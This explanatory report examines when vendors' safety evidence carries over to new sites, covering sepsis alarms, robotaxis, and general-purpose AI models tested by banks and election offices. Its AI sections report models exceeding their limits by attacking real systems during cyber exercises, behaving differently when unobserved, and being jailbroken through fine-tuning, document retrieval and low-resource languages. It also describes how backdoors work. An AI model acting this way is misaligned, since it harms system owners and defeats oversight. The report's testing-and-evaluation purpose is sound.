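1. Does the evidence concern the same version, with the same settings and the same connected equipment? If only the alarm threshold has changed, the AUROC still applies, but the sensitivity and the number of false alarms do not.
2. Did the old tests include every important condition at the new site? If one is missing, the deployer has to test it or keep the system away from it.
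3. Why should the system perform equally well on similar cases in both places? If nobody can give a reason that someone familiar with the new site accepts, the deployer needs local cases with known outcomes.
4. Would the worst plausible result be acceptable? The deployer can use the low end of the prediction interval or the limit from the largest exposure ratio. If even that would do, it can carry the evidence over and monitor the system in use.
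5. Could a feasible local test change the decision? If the test would be too small, joining other sites in a shared study is a better use of the money.

Often, some of the evidence for a single safety claim can be carried over while the rest must be gathered again. Suppose a robotaxi company with a long record in Phoenix wants to open in Denver with the same cars and software. Dry junctions make up a similar share of driving in both cities, and there is no obvious reason for the cars to handle them differently, so most of the evidence about junction crashes carries over. Snow is almost absent in Phoenix but makes up a substantial share of winter driving in Denver, so the upper limit that the Phoenix record can place on the failure rate in Denver is too high to be useful. The company can rely on its Phoenix record for dry roads, but it has to test the cars in snow or take them off the road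 when it snows.

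## How much data and money does a local check take?

The number of records a hospital needs to measure a sepsis alarm's sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it catches, depends mostly on how common sepsis is there. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, the hospital needs 139 patients with sepsis. That means about 2,000 records if 7% of patients have it, and nearly 7,000 if 2% do.

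### How many records an accuracy test needs

The number of cases comes from this formula:

positive cases = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ margin²

The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. Sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) reflects how far chance can move the result, and it is largest when the alarm catches half the cases. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a margin of 0.05, the calculation is 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.0025, which gives just over 138 patients with the condition. Dividing that by the share of patients who have the condition gives the total number of records needed.

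| Margin | Positive cases | Records if 7% have the condition | Records if 2% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points either way | 35 | 500 | 1,750 |
| 5 points | 139 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| 3 points | 385 | 5,500 | 19,250 |

In *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025) recommend a margin of error of five points or less. They suggest planning the test around the performance the model's developers published, but if that figure is too optimistic, the test will be too small. For an alarm that catches 60% of cases, as Epic's does at Michigan, a five-point margin requires 369 cases. At Michigan's sepsis rate, that is about 9,000 visits, or six months of patients for a hospital that admits 50 a day.

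Testing a vendor's claim can take less data than measuring the true figure. Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, calculate how many patients a study needs to detect a difference from a target AUROC or calibration. The same reasoning works for sensitivity. Suppose the vendor claims 90% sensitivity and the hospital would reject the alarm at 80%. With about 70 positive cases, the hospital would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting that shortfall and a 5% chance of rejecting an alarm that meets the claim. Detecting a drop to 85% would take about 250 cases.

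False alarms are much easier to measure than sensitivity because most patients don't have the condition. At a hospital with Michigan's results, about 920 visits would produce 175 alarms, enough to estimate the percentage of alarms that are correct, to within five points. Staff would have to read only those 175 charts. To measure sensitivity, someone also has to find the cases that the alarm missed.

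A hospital with few positive cases can add older ones. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a study of a laboratory test for several infections, needed 1,383 people by the formula above if 10% had each infection on average. That average did not guarantee enough cases of the rarer infections, so the researchers planned to add archived and artificial samples. Extra positive cases help to measure sensitivity but distort the share of alarms that are correct, which depends on how common the condition is.

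### Subgroups and calibration

A hospital that wants a separate figure for each group of patients needs enough cases in each group. If a fifth of the patients with sepsis are 80 or over, finding 139 of these older patients takes about 700 sepsis cases, or about 10,000 records if 7% of patients have sepsis. A smaller sample can still expose a large gap. If an alarm catches 40% of 80 older patients with sepsis and 65% of 320 younger ones, the difference is very unlikely to be chance. But with the same numbers of patients, the hospital would probably miss a gap of five percentage points.

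Checking a model's calibration often takes more data than checking its AUROC. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, planned a new test of a model that predicts whether hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate. In this population, 43% of patients deteriorated. The test needed 347 patients for the AUROC but 949, including 408 who deteriorated, for the calibration slope, which shows whether predicted risks are too extreme or too moderate.

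Riley and colleagues also simulated small tests of the same model, assuming that its predictions were perfectly calibrated. With 100 patients, the measured rate of deterioration among those with a predicted risk below 5% ranged from about 0 to 30%. The usual rule of thumb of 100 to 200 cases of deterioration would require 233 to 466 patients here, which they consider too few. They also doubt that increasing the sample from 949 patients to 2,137 is worthwhile, because it would add little precision. A hospital can run such a simulation before it pays for any data.

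### Harms too rare to count

The upper limit on the failure rate of reactor software that passes every test also applies to rare harms in hospitals and on the roads. If no harm has occurred, the limit at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of uses, a shortcut known as the "rule of three". A hospital that sees no serious harm in 1,000 patients can rule out a rate above about three in 1,000, but not a rate of two in 1,000.

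Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to automated cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse, a company would need:

3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles without a death

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

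Even a much safer fleet could fail this test. Over 275 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths. A fleet five times as safe would average 0.6 deaths and still have a 45% chance of at least one. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of only setting an upper limit on it, would require data on about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

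ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, uses the same formula to decide how far a car must drive without a specified failure. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that the company can't extend the test after a failure, because extra attempts make it easier for an unsafe car to pass. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini notes that the argument also holds only if the system and the way people use it stay the same. Strictly, a major software update restarts the count.

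By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271 million driverless miles across five areas and said this was still too few for a statistical comparison of deaths. No single city can therefore prove that robotaxis have a low risk of killing people before the service starts there.

### What a city can measure sooner

Injury crashes are common enough for a local check to give an answer within a year or two of launch. Waymo (2025) left Atlanta out of its comparison with human drivers because it had too few miles there. By June 2026 it had driven 8.6 million miles in the Atlanta area without a serious-injury crash, which its website lists as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over the same distance. By the rule of three, Waymo's true rate could be as high as 0.35 per million miles, compared with the human rate of 0.22, so these data don't yet show that its cars have fewer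 serious-injury crashes. The evidence is much stronger for crashes with any injury, of which Waymo had about seven and human drivers would have had 56.

Minor crashes add up even faster. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counted 648 reported Waymo crashes in four cities over 11 months, or about five or six per million miles. The 74 in Austin were enough to estimate the local crash rate to within about 23%, provided the mileage was accurate. But California's 25,000 test miles are too few to estimate even this rate, so that check has to wait until after launch.

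Minor crashes are an imperfect substitute for serious ones. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, judged that a typical driver would have reported only 22% of 736 automated vehicle crashes to the police. Counting only those crashes, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, according to the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The overall crash rate therefore correctly showed a benefit but understated the reduction in injury crashes, which it could overstate for another company's cars.

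Small samples can also mislead. The same study found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate, but Collision Repair Mag reports that Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the average human rate across the study's four cities, people would have had about two crashes over that distance. One crash more or less could therefore have changed the result by about half, and a city that banned the cars because of it could have been reacting to chance. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had.

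Near misses are more common than crashes but harder to interpret. A cautious car may log many because it often brakes hard, while a car that fails to detect a cyclist logs none. To use near misses, a city would need cameras outside the car, a fixed definition of a near miss, and evidence that near misses of that kind predict injuries.

A scenario test can quickly check one specific behavior. If a car stops correctly for a school bus 60 times in a row, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5% on its failure rate under those test conditions. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 300 correct stops in a row. Waymo has used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. It reports that its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A new city could ask for the same test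 on its own fatal crashes. This would show how the software handles the dangers that already kill people there, but not whether it adds new ones.

### What the work costs

Public prices are a poor guide to the cost of local validation. The first company to offer validation under CHAI's scheme gave no exact figures, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*. It charges developers based on what data they need, how long they need it and how complex the model is. A simple model takes a week or two and is "not particularly expensive", while one that combines scans, genetic data and doctors' notes costs more. The King's Fund, a British health think tank, quotes an interviewee who says organisations often drop plans to spend £100,000 of their own once someone else has done the work, but this is a round number mentioned in conversation rather than an actual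 budget.

A hospital can estimate its own costs, starting with labelling, which means confirming what was wrong with each patient. If a clinician is paid $150 an hour and takes 10 minutes per chart, both of which are assumptions rather than published figures, each chart costs $25. The 2,000 charts for a common condition would then cost $50,000, and the 7,000 for a rarer one $175,000. Having a second clinician read every chart would double both totals. Diagnosis codes are nearly free, but they may not match how the doctors who will use the alarm define the disease.

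Staff time is partly a fixed cost. AHRA, an association of radiology managers, describes a hospital AI committee with radiologists, compliance officers, and informatics, quality and IT staff. Eight people who meet for two hours a month spend 192 hours a year, or about $29,000 at the same wage, not counting any testing. A large hospital can spread that cost over dozens of tools.

The same method gives rough figures for the other two fields. California's 25,000 test miles take about 1,000 hours at 25 miles per hour, so a specialist paid $50 an hour would cost $50,000. Cars, maps, depots and engineers would probably cost far more. New York City's permit costs $5,000 a year. For a factory, four engineers at $1,200 a day each could run a five-day site acceptance test for $24,000. If the production line earns $50,000 a day, a one-day delay would cost more than the test.

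### When a test is worth its price

Suppose a hospital thinks an alarm has a 20% chance of doing net harm there, which would cost $1 million over a three-year contract. If the alarm is good, it is worth $300,000. A test costs $50,000, catches 80% of harmful systems and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones, which are roughly the error rates of the 70-case test above.

- Harm avoided: 20% × 80% × $1,000,000 = $160,000
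- Good systems lost: 80% × 5% × $300,000 = $12,000
- Net value of the test: $160,000 − $12,000 − $50,000 = $98,000

Switching the alarm on without the test has an expected value of $40,000, so testing more than triples the expected value. The table shows how much each input would have to change, with the others held fixed, before the hospital should skip the test.

| Input | Example | Switch on without testing | Refuse without testing |
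|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of net harm | 20% | Below 8% | Above 48% |
| Cost of that harm | $1 million | Below $390,000 | Above $4.45 million |
| Value of a good system | $300,000 | Above $2.75 million | Below $120,000 |
| Cost of the test | $50,000 | Above $148,000 | – |
| Harmful systems caught | 80% | Below 31% | – |
| Good systems rejected | 5% | Above 46% | – |

The conclusion holds even if the figures in the last two rows are far off, so even a fairly crude test can be worth buying. It depends more on the chance of harm, which is also the hardest input to estimate. If a vendor has good results at many similar hospitals, that chance might be below 8%, and the $50,000 would then be better spent elsewhere.

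The example assumes that rejection is the only response to a bad result. If a new threshold could turn half of the harmful systems that the test catches into good ones, the test would be worth $24,000 more. A hospital that has already decided to switch on the alarm regardless of the result gains nothing by paying for the test.

### The cost of waiting

The calculation also assumes that the test causes no delay. After a test, the alarm's expected value is $188,000 over the contract, or about $5,200 a month, so a delay of 19 months would cancel the test's benefit. If a good system were worth $1 million instead of $300,000, a delay of three and a half months would cancel it. A system that saves many lives therefore needs a fast test, ideally on old records while the hospital is still negotiating the contract.

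Waymo estimates that, at about 4 million miles a week, its cars prevent one serious-injury crash every eight days. In a new city, a fleet driving 200,000 miles a week would prevent about one such crash in six months if it did equally well, so delaying its launch by six months would mean about one more crash. But if the cars had serious-injury crashes at twice the human rate there, launching without the delay would cause about one extra. Waymo's record in other cities suggests that the first outcome is much more likely. If so, the delay would probably do more harm than good, unless the city has some hazard that the record doesn't cover.

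Both figures are based on the assumption that robotaxi trips replace human driving. Delay also costs less if the company can use the same cars in another city while it waits.

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, consider a longer period, in which small early risks may lead to larger gains later. Waymo cites RAND research that found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much better ones. This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but a weaker one against a short local check, because it assumes the cars are already safer than people.

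### Small sites and shared work

A hospital that sees 1,000 patients a year, 2% of whom have the condition, gets 20 positive cases a year. It would need seven years to collect 139, and by then the vendor would probably have replaced the software. Ten such hospitals could collect that many in about eight months by pooling their cases. But the alarm could work badly at one hospital without the pooled result showing it, so pooling is safest when the hospitals have similar patients, equipment and records.

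Small hospitals also lack staff. The radiologist Bibb Allen said in Health Imaging's *Concerns raised over how hospitals can validate radiology AI algorithms* that many community hospitals' IT teams are "maxed out". The American College of Radiology built its AI-Lab software partly for this reason. Health Education England calls for funded teams of clinical, technical and administrative staff to carry out local validation and audits.

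Separate studies everywhere would also waste money. If 2,000 hospitals each spent $50,000 studying the same product, they would spend $100 million in total. A shared study costing $1 million, followed by a $10,000 installation and threshold check at each site, would cost $21 million. The $79 million saved could fund full studies at the hospitals that differ most from the rest, though the saving would disappear if the shared study missed a local problem that did enough harm.

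The King's Fund describes a version of this arrangement in which organisations with larger technical teams test a product first, and a joint board recommends successful ones to the others. The interviewee's remark about the £100,000, "If you've done it, we'll do it too", also shows the risk. Another organisation's testing is a good reason to skip repeating the code tests, but not to copy its threshold.

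A staged rollout limits the harm from a bad system, but evidence comes in more slowly. If the hospital in the money example starts with one of ten equal wards for three months, it exposes patients to less than 1% of the possible $1 million in harm. But at 50 admissions a day and Michigan's sepsis rate, that ward would see only about 18 cases, and it would take almost a year to reach 70. The hospital can avoid this delay by running the alarm silently on the other nine wards at the same time. Those wards would see 70 cases in less than six weeks, while the hospital uses the first ward to learn whether nurses respond to the alarms.

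## Can users of general-purpose AI models test safety claims for themselves?

A general-purpose model, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, has too many possible uses for its vendor to test them all. A bank might use a model to answer questions about mortgages, while a hospital uses the same one to summarise colonoscopy reports. Each can test for the errors that matter in its own application, often within a few weeks. But neither can learn much about rare catastrophic behaviour or flaws hidden inside the model, which take inside access or specialist skills to study.

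### What vendors claim and what deployers change

Vendors publish safety results in model reports, often called system cards. These typically cover how often the model refuses harmful requests, how well it resists manipulation, how often it gets facts wrong, and how it behaves as an agent (using software tools to carry out a task over many steps). The results come from the vendor's own test set-up, which usually differs a good deal from the deployer's.

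| What changes | Example at a bank | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "Always give the customer an answer" | The model invents an answer it would otherwise have declined to give |
| Documents | The bank's mortgage guides | An answer relies on last year's interest rates |
| Tools | A link to the payment system | A wrong answer becomes a wrong payment |
| Permissions | Payments without staff approval | Nobody stops the wrong payment |
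| Language | Customers write in Polish | Answers and refusals become less reliable |
| Users | Worried borrowers replace trained testers | They leave out facts the model needs |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | Thousands of the bank's old replies | The training weakens the model's refusals |
| Interface | The bank connects through the developer interface | Safeguards in the vendor's own app are missing |

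### Adding documents

Many deployers use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches documents the deployer has chosen for passages relevant to a user's question and adds them to the request. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) compared the safety of 11 models with and without RAG. They tested the models on 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with the five most relevant paragraphs from English Wikipedia. Another AI model judged whether each answer was unsafe. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for five of the models.

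| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | Documents with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Only about 5% of the retrieved sets of documents contained a harmful answer, so bad documents can't explain most of the increase. Llama-3-8B's overall rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% (about 17 answers) to 9.2% (more than 500), and 82% of the unsafe answers followed harmless documents. In one case, a model turned a passage about police using GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. Models also added material from their training, although the instructions limited them to the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training teaches a model to refuse direct questions but doesn't carry over to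 summarising documents because the task is too different.

Gemma-7B seems to be an exception, but it also refused 22% of the harmless questions that the researchers used to test how well it works with documents. A deployer that tested it only with harmful requests could mistake a model that is bad at the job for a safe one.

The models' safety ranking stayed mostly the same once they had documents. A vendor's refusal rate therefore helps a deployer choose between models, even though it poorly predicts the rate in a finished application. Prompts that defeated a model's safeguards when it had no documents often failed once it had them, so a deployer needs new attacks designed for the whole application.

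Newer models have replaced all of these, and Claude's results show that a large increase isn't inevitable. The rates also apply only to people who ask harmful questions, probably a small minority of a bank's customers.

### Filters made for other risks

A deployer can add a filter, which is a separate model that checks requests and answers for unsafe content. Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, tested four open filters at Bloomberg, the financial information company. Staff had attacked Bloomberg's question-answering systems in four exercises, and annotators labelled 5,898 of the resulting 10,400 requests as unsafe. The unsafe ones included attempts to get confidential information or trading strategies that could amount to market abuse.

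With their standard settings, the filters caught only 7% to 22% of the unsafe requests and flagged at most 0.5% of 649 ordinary business questions. The researchers then added descriptions of the financial risks to the filters' instructions. ShieldGemma, one of the filters, then caught 35% of the unsafe requests, up from 10%, but it also flagged about a third of the ordinary questions.

The filters' developers had not designed them to detect insider trading, so part of this result does not contradict the developers' claims. But the filters also did worse on general risks that they were supposed to cover, such as violence and self-harm. Llama Guard 3 has a published score of 0.94 on a scale that balances missed cases against false alarms, where 1.0 is perfect. It scored 0.34 on general risks in the Bloomberg data.

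False alarms matter more in real use, where attacks are rare, than in an exercise full of attacks. Gehrmann and colleagues give the example of a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of requests when only one request in 10,000 is malicious. Even if the filter caught every malicious request, it would block about 100 legitimate requests for each malicious one. The same base-rate problem makes most sepsis alarms false.

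### Fine-tuning and language

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed much of the protection in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened refusals, though by less, and this finding is more relevant to an honest deployer. A bank that fine-tunes a model on old customer emails should therefore repeat its safety tests, even if it has checked every email for harmful content.

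Safety training can also be weaker in languages with little training text. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. For 79% of the requests, GPT-4 gave harmful help in at least one of these languages, compared with under 1% in English. Both experiments used models that are now old, so their figures are a reason to test a new model but don't predict how it will behave.

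Problems can arise in widely spoken languages too. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, report a test of seven AI services before the 2026 US midterm elections. The same voting questions got a refusal, an error message or no answer 32% of the time in Spanish, compared with 14% in English. A refusal doesn't mislead a voter, but it is still a failure for an election office that promised help in both languages.

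### A dispute over which interface to test

In the same test, 13.9% of a sample of October's answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong, and 5.9% could cause a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About one in three of Claude's answers to these questions was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, responded that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). Software companies use this interface to build Claude into their own products, while most of the public uses Anthropic's app or website. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web interface.

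The interface does not explain the errors if the nonprofit is right, but if Anthropic is right, a county that built a voting assistant through the developer interface might get the version without the safeguards. The county should test through the interface its voters will use and ask the vendor which safeguards come with it.

In 2024, after reporters and researchers tested five models through developer interfaces, Meta and Google said their consumer chatbots would better reflect their work on election accuracy. Anthropic said its election safeguards would reach its chatbot first. The reporters then put six questions to the consumer versions, according to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*. One was whether a voter in Texas may wear a hat supporting a candidate. GPT-4 had said yes through the developer interface, but the ChatGPT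 website more accurately explained that Texas bans such clothing near polling places. The comparison is loose, because the two rounds took place weeks apart and used different OpenAI models. In the consumer tests, neither ChatGPT nor Claude sent users to the voting websites their makers had promised.

A vendor's overall error rate can also be low even if the model often makes errors on one kind of question. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of American conversations on its consumer app concern elections or voting. If a third of those conversations contained an error, they would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the app's overall error rate. In a county's voting assistant, nearly every conversation would be about voting, so about a third of all conversations would contain an error.

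### A test that was not sealed off

Sometimes the deployer's description of the setting is wrong. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that the exercise had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. They also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's released products, which is standard in such exercises. The people running the exercises had relied on an assumption about the setting, much as Ariane 5's engineers relied on Ariane 4's speed.

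An internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 continued, and in its written reasoning it kept describing the setting as a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was real. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured finishing the task and had taken reckless actions.

Anthropic then recreated parts of the incidents to test other models. In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A result for one version is therefore a poor guide to the next, even with the same tools and task. The exact rates are uncertain because the exercise, unlike the original incidents, was a simulation.

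Safeguards outside the model also made a large difference. Anthropic found that the filters in Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied most closely, and that the filters in the automatic mode of Claude Code, its programming tool, would have blocked two of them. A company that builds an agent needs to know whether its own product includes these protections.

Deployers often make similar assumptions, for instance that a test database contains no real customers or that an agent can read records but not change them. These take little effort to check. An engineer can try to reach an outside website from inside the supposedly closed system, or attempt a payment that the system should block. Some agents need the internet to do their jobs, so closing the connection would not solve everything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes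 a separate British government test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

### How far good behaviour carries over

Vendors can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so they need its good behaviour to carry over to new ones. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is different from acting. Training on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

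Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. A vendor could therefore report an excellent score on a well-known test without making the model much safer elsewhere, and a deployer seldom knows which cases the vendor trained on.

Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), is more pessimistic. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since the earlier experiments show that some methods generalize much better than others. But they give a deployer no reason to assume that a model that behaved well in the vendor's tests will also behave well with new documents and tools.

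### How to test an application

The first step is to turn the vendor's general claim into a local one. For the bank's mortgage assistant, it might be:

> The March release of the model, with the bank's instructions and documents (version), answers mortgage questions (use) from customers writing in English or Polish on the bank's website (setting). No more than 2% of its answers contain an error that could cost the customer money (measure and threshold).

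The bank then collects test cases. It could take 300 real questions from emails and phone calls, remove personal details and have its mortgage specialists list what a correct answer must include. It could add 40 unusual cases, such as a question about a mortgage it no longer sells, and 60 attempts at misuse, such as a request for another customer's balance. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), an election study by a research group, used a similar mix for each state, with 15 ordinary voting questions and five built around disputed claims. The bank should report the misuse results separately, because such attempts make up a much larger share of the test than of normal business.

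The test also needs questions that sound suspicious but deserve an answer. For example, a customer who asks how criminals steal mortgage deposits is probably trying to protect their own.

Next, the bank tests the whole application, with the same interface, filters, documents and permissions that customers will get. The bank should test an agent that can make payments on a copy of the payment system that an engineer has confirmed is separate from the live one. It should also run important cases several times, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. If the assistant gets a case wrong one time in ten, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem, while twenty runs have about a 12% chance.

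Reading every answer takes time, so many testers use another language model to score them. People still need to check a sample, including answers that the scoring model passed. Suppose the model marks 20 of 400 answers as wrong. Staff read all 20 and agree that 15 are wrong. They also read 100 of the other 380 and find four more errors, which suggests about 15 errors among all 380. The estimated error rate is then 30 out of 400, or 7.5%, compared with 5% from the scoring model alone. Staff read 120 answers instead of 400.

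The bank should repeat the test after each model update and after major changes to its instructions or documents. It should compare individual cases as well as totals. Suppose the old and new versions each get 12 answers wrong, but 10 of the new version's errors are on different questions. The error rate is unchanged, but staff who have learned to watch for the old mistakes will miss most of the new ones. The bank should also withhold some test cases from the vendor so that they can't end up in the next model's training data.

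### What deployers found hard in Singapore

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot tried this kind of testing on real products in 2025. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how the pilot matched 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation belongs to IMDA, the Singapore government agency for digital media and communications. Most of the applications were already in use, and 12 of the 17 had a person involved in the workflow.

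The organisations measured different things because they were concerned about different failures. Changi Airport counted questions that its chatbot had wrongly refused to answer. Standard Chartered, a bank, looked for invented or contradictory statements in emails drafted for wealth managers, and checked whether the same information produced similar drafts each time. A company in Malaysia worried about answers that might offend religious or racial sensitivities. Only five of the 17 projects used standard benchmarks, mostly for general risks such as toxic content or insecure code. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* also describes public benchmarks as a starting point that rarely covers everything a finished system will face.

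AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that 13 of the 17 participants found getting the right test data a major challenge. Few had suitable historical records, so many invented realistic cases or used AI to generate them. Scoring was also difficult. A general measure of summary quality might weight every fact in a colonoscopy report equally, even though a wrong polyp count could make the whole summary useless.

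The AI Verify Foundation reports that most testers used a few hundred cases and that many projects took 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks. At the $150 an hour assumed earlier for a clinician, that time would cost $7,500 to $15,000. Confidentiality rules sometimes kept testers from seeing the data, the instructions or even the application. When they couldn't see the steps between a question and an answer, they had trouble telling whether a mistake came from the document search or the model. They also competed for the time of experts who could judge the answers.

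The pilot is good evidence that ordinary organisations can get their applications tested, but weaker evidence that they can do the testing themselves, because its rules required outside testers. It also can't show whether the tests made the products safer, because the organisers chose not to collect the results. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that some participants wanted accreditation for testing firms and common standards, so that two firms testing the same system would reach the same result.

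Singapore has since made the pilot a permanent programme. A smaller organisation can start with IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, a voluntary guide that explains how to test for five common risks, decide how much testing is needed, and set a passing score.

### What most deployers can't check

A few hundred test cases can't rule out rare catastrophic behaviour, for the same reason that 25,000 miles can't establish a robotaxi's death rate. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity, far more than any ordinary deployer has, and found only the four incidents. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of them.

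Backdoors are even harder to find. A backdoor is harmful behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase or number that someone planted in its training data. If the trigger were a random eight-digit code, a tester who tried a million different codes would have a 1% chance of finding it. Specialists can examine the training data and the model's internal workings, but a company that uses the model through an interface usually can't examine either.

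Testing for dangerous capabilities, such as help with making biological weapons, takes experts and secure facilities. The tests also need a version of the model with some safeguards removed, because a refusal doesn't show what the model could do without those safeguards. A bank that uses the model has little reason to repeat this work, because the model has the same underlying knowledge at every company. One thorough study can serve them all, at least until someone fine-tunes the model or gives it new tools.

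Models that behave differently when tested are a problem for every evaluator, including the vendor. In Anthropic's recreated exercises, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. When researchers questioned Claude Mythos 5 about its incident, it was more likely to acknowledge possible harm if told that no outside observer would see the answer. A deployer can reduce the problem by using realistic cases or running a silent trial on live requests, but a model might still behave differently in a rare situation that neither includes.

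Even the vendor can misjudge its own findings. When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents in July 2026, it described them as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written in their reasoning that the systems were simulated. By September it had rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence and studied the models' internal activity, and it concluded that the models' behaviour was also at fault. Its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

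Deployers can often limit the damage from a risk they can't measure. An assistant with no access to the payment system can't send money to the wrong person, even if the model misbehaves. If a bank needs the assistant to make payments, it can cap their size and require staff approval. An engineer can test these limits directly, but to test the model's behaviour, they would have to anticipate the situation in which it goes wrong.

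Users depend on specialists with inside access to test the rest. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). In November OpenAI agreed to let METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire work inside the company. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI, 2026).

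Review by outside evaluators is clearly better than a system card written only by the vendor, because the evaluators can examine evidence that customers never see. But they don't have the bank's documents, customers or payment system. If they find a serious flaw, a redaction or delay could also keep the bank from learning about it in time to switch the assistant off.

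## Which rules already require local checks, and what have they achieved?

Since April 2003, federal rules have required American medical laboratories to check a manufacturer's figures on site for every new test except the simplest kinds, before they report any patient's result. But it is largely up to an American hospital whether to test a sepsis alarm on its own patients, and up to a bank whether to test its mortgage assistant before launch. Rules for banks, federal agencies and European deployers cover AI more directly than the laboratory rules do, but they require less or are easier to avoid.

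### Clinical laboratories

Suppose a hospital laboratory buys a new analyser that measures lactate in blood. The current regulation, eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, requires the laboratory to show that it can roughly match the manufacturer's accuracy (how close readings are to the true value), precision (how closely repeated readings agree) and range of reportable values. The laboratory must also verify that the manufacturer's normal values suit its own patients.

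A laboratory that modifies the test can no longer rely on the manufacturer's figures. It must establish its own and determine which other substances in the blood could distort the result. The same applies to a test the laboratory built itself. When a hospital tunes a sepsis alarm, the vendor's figures also describe a different version, but this regulation does not require the hospital to test the tuned one.

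After the launch, the laboratory must run at least two samples with different known concentrations on each day of use, and it can't report patients' results if the readings are off. It also has to recheck the machine's calibration at least every six months and after replacing a part that could affect the results.

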